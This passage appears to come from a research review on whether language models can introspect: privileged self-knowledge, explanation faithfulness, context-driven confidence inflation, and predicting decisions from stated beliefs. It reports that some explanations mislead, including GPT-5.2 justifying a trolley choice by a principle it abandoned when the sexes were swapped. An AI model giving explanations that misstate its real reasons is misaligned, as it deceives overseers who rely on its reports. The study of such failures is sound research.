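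Access to the activations did not improve predictions here either. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits on Gemma with an AUROC of 0.814 from the conversation alone, and 0.808 to 0.812 when it could also use one of three tools that translate activations into words or labelled features. The tools' output often included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, the tools were not trained on the behaviour being predicted, so a probe trained on it might do better.

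The result conflicts with *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, in which Li and colleagues found a self-advantage for the same two models when every edit removed a hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model facing varied questions must first learn its own general tendencies and would need more data before any private information helped.

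In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that a report can depend on the computation it describes. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how removing a hint or another cue would change its response, using labels based on its behaviour before the training. A penalty kept its ordinary behaviour close to the original, but some responses still changed. For example, if the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, the label would be that removing the hint changes the answer. That label is false for the trained model if it answers B both times. When the old label and the new behaviour disagreed, the trained model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints on MMLU, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, explanations fitted the original model better.

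The researchers also replaced activations at many positions and layers with those from another prompt. Replacements that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected, because the request for an explanation begins with the original prompt. But the correlation was only 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty, so training with the penalty seems to have linked the answer and explanation more closely. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes shared computation between the answer and explanation as a test of introspection, because researchers can check for it without judging what the explanation says.

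### Explanations that help someone else predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether a model's explanation helps another model predict it. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions based on data tables, such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with some moral dilemmas. A predictor model received one answer and had to guess the answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. It guessed once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

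gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the percentage reduction in prediction errors, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 9/30, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, but some were misleading. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it avoids active intervention, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

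Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations produced a higher gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Since predictors were right about 70% of the time without explanations, this amounts to roughly 0.5 to 1.3 points of accuracy. Part of the difference may come from hidden reasoning that the model could use when explaining itself, but the gain was also 1.7 points higher for the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering.

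A model's explanations consistently predict its own answers better than another model's explanations do, but this does not require any insight into how the model reached its answer. Suppose one model generally gives more weight to age and another to cholesterol. Each will tend to mention that factor in its explanations and rely on it in similar cases. The first model's explanations will then predict its answers better than the second model's explanations do, even if neither model can report what happened inside it when it answered.

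### Why the studies disagree

The four comparisons with other models differ in what has to be predicted and in how much the outsider knows.

| Study | What has to be predicted | What the outsider has | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of one short response | The same training examples | 13 to 17 points of accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often a behaviour occurs across many prompts | No training on the model | 0.02 in correlation |
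| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes a behaviour | The same training examples | None found |
| Mayne and colleagues | The answer to a similar case | Only its own explanation of the same answer | 1.7 to 4.3 points of gain |

The advantage was largest when the model could compute the response while answering the question about it. Blandfort and Pawar point out that no single pass through a model contains information about how often it shows a behaviour across many prompts, so the model cannot read that rate out. An edited prompt is an intermediate case, because the model would have to work out what it would do on a prompt it has not received and compare that with what it did.

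The outsider in Mayne and colleagues' test was also much weaker than the outsiders in the tests with training, because it had no record of how the other model behaves. An outsider trained on such a record might learn which factors the model favours, and a small advantage of this kind would then disappear.

The results also depend on the choice of prompts. Binder and colleagues chose tasks on which models respond differently, but Karvonen and colleagues did not limit their test to cases where Qwen and Llama behave differently. Shared tendencies could therefore hide a weak private signal, as they did for self-probes on factual questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

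### Stated confidence in a changed context

The most common way to get a self-report from a model is to ask how confident it is. The model's ratings are a crude measure even without added text in the prompt. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites studies in which models' ratings cluster near the top of the scale and agree only weakly to moderately with the probabilities the models give to their answers. In *LLM Microscope*, ratings also failed to separate correct passages from misleading ones.

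Irrelevant text placed before a problem can raise a model's stated confidence in the same reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) took Qwen3-32B's reasoning on school competition mathematics problems, cut off the last 64 tokens and asked the model how confident it was in the partial solution. They then placed the same problem and partial solution after passages from Shakespeare's plays, or after a conversation about another problem, and asked again. The table shows the percentage of partial solutions to which the model gave the highest confidence rating.

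| Where the model wrote the solution | Rated alone | After 128 irrelevant tokens | After 16,000 irrelevant tokens | After another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0 | 68.0 | 90.4 | 78.4 |
| After irrelevant text | 41.2 | 48.2 | 85.4 | 64.4 |

An operator who trusts only top ratings would accept 62 of 100 solutions without the Shakespeare and about 90 with it. The ratings also become less useful for ranking, because about 90 solutions share the same score. *Don't Ask* avoids such ties in its own ratings by using the probability the model gives each digit, rather than the digit it outputs.

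The model's behaviour changed along with its ratings. When Rodionov and colleagues let it continue from the same point, it finished reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases without the added text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. Words such as "wait" and "but" became rarer. The model may therefore be accurately reporting an internal state that makes it stop checking. If so, the output of a probe trained on the same partial solutions to predict when the model will stop should rise along with the rating.

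Nothing suggests that the extra confidence was justified. In a test on olympiad problems, the researchers told two other models to check solutions that the models had written after irrelevant text. After checking, Gemma 4 31B got 71.8% right when the irrelevant text had been removed and 68.3% when it was still there. Qwen3.5-27B got 69.3% and 68.5%, respectively.

### Predicting a model from its other answers

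An operator can also predict a model's behaviour without reading its activations or asking it about itself. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Three questions asked how likely something was, for example that the patient has the disease. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

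They assume that one number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all its answers to a case. For each decision j, the probability that the model says yes is given by

log-odds of yes = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z

The researchers fit the constants α_j and β_j on other cases. With α = 1.39 and β = 2, for example, the model answers yes 20% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is one third, and 80% of the time when z is 0.5. To predict a decision in a new case, they estimate z from the model's other answers and put it into the formula.

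For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly (a generalisation of AUROC). For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions depended more on wording. They often had to be more confident before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet.

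These stated probabilities predict behaviour much better than the self-reports in *Strangers to Themselves*, probably because they are about the patient or the game rather than the model. The model doesn't have to know how it behaves, since the researchers learn from its record how its decisions follow from its estimates. But high scores don't show that the model has information only it can access, because the main experiments don't test whether another model's answers would predict its decisions equally well.

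The method also depends on context. For Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for the probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after the same reasoning as the decision generally predicted it better than answers given after different reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin. An operator using this method should ask for the probability in the same context as the decision, with the same documents and reasoning.
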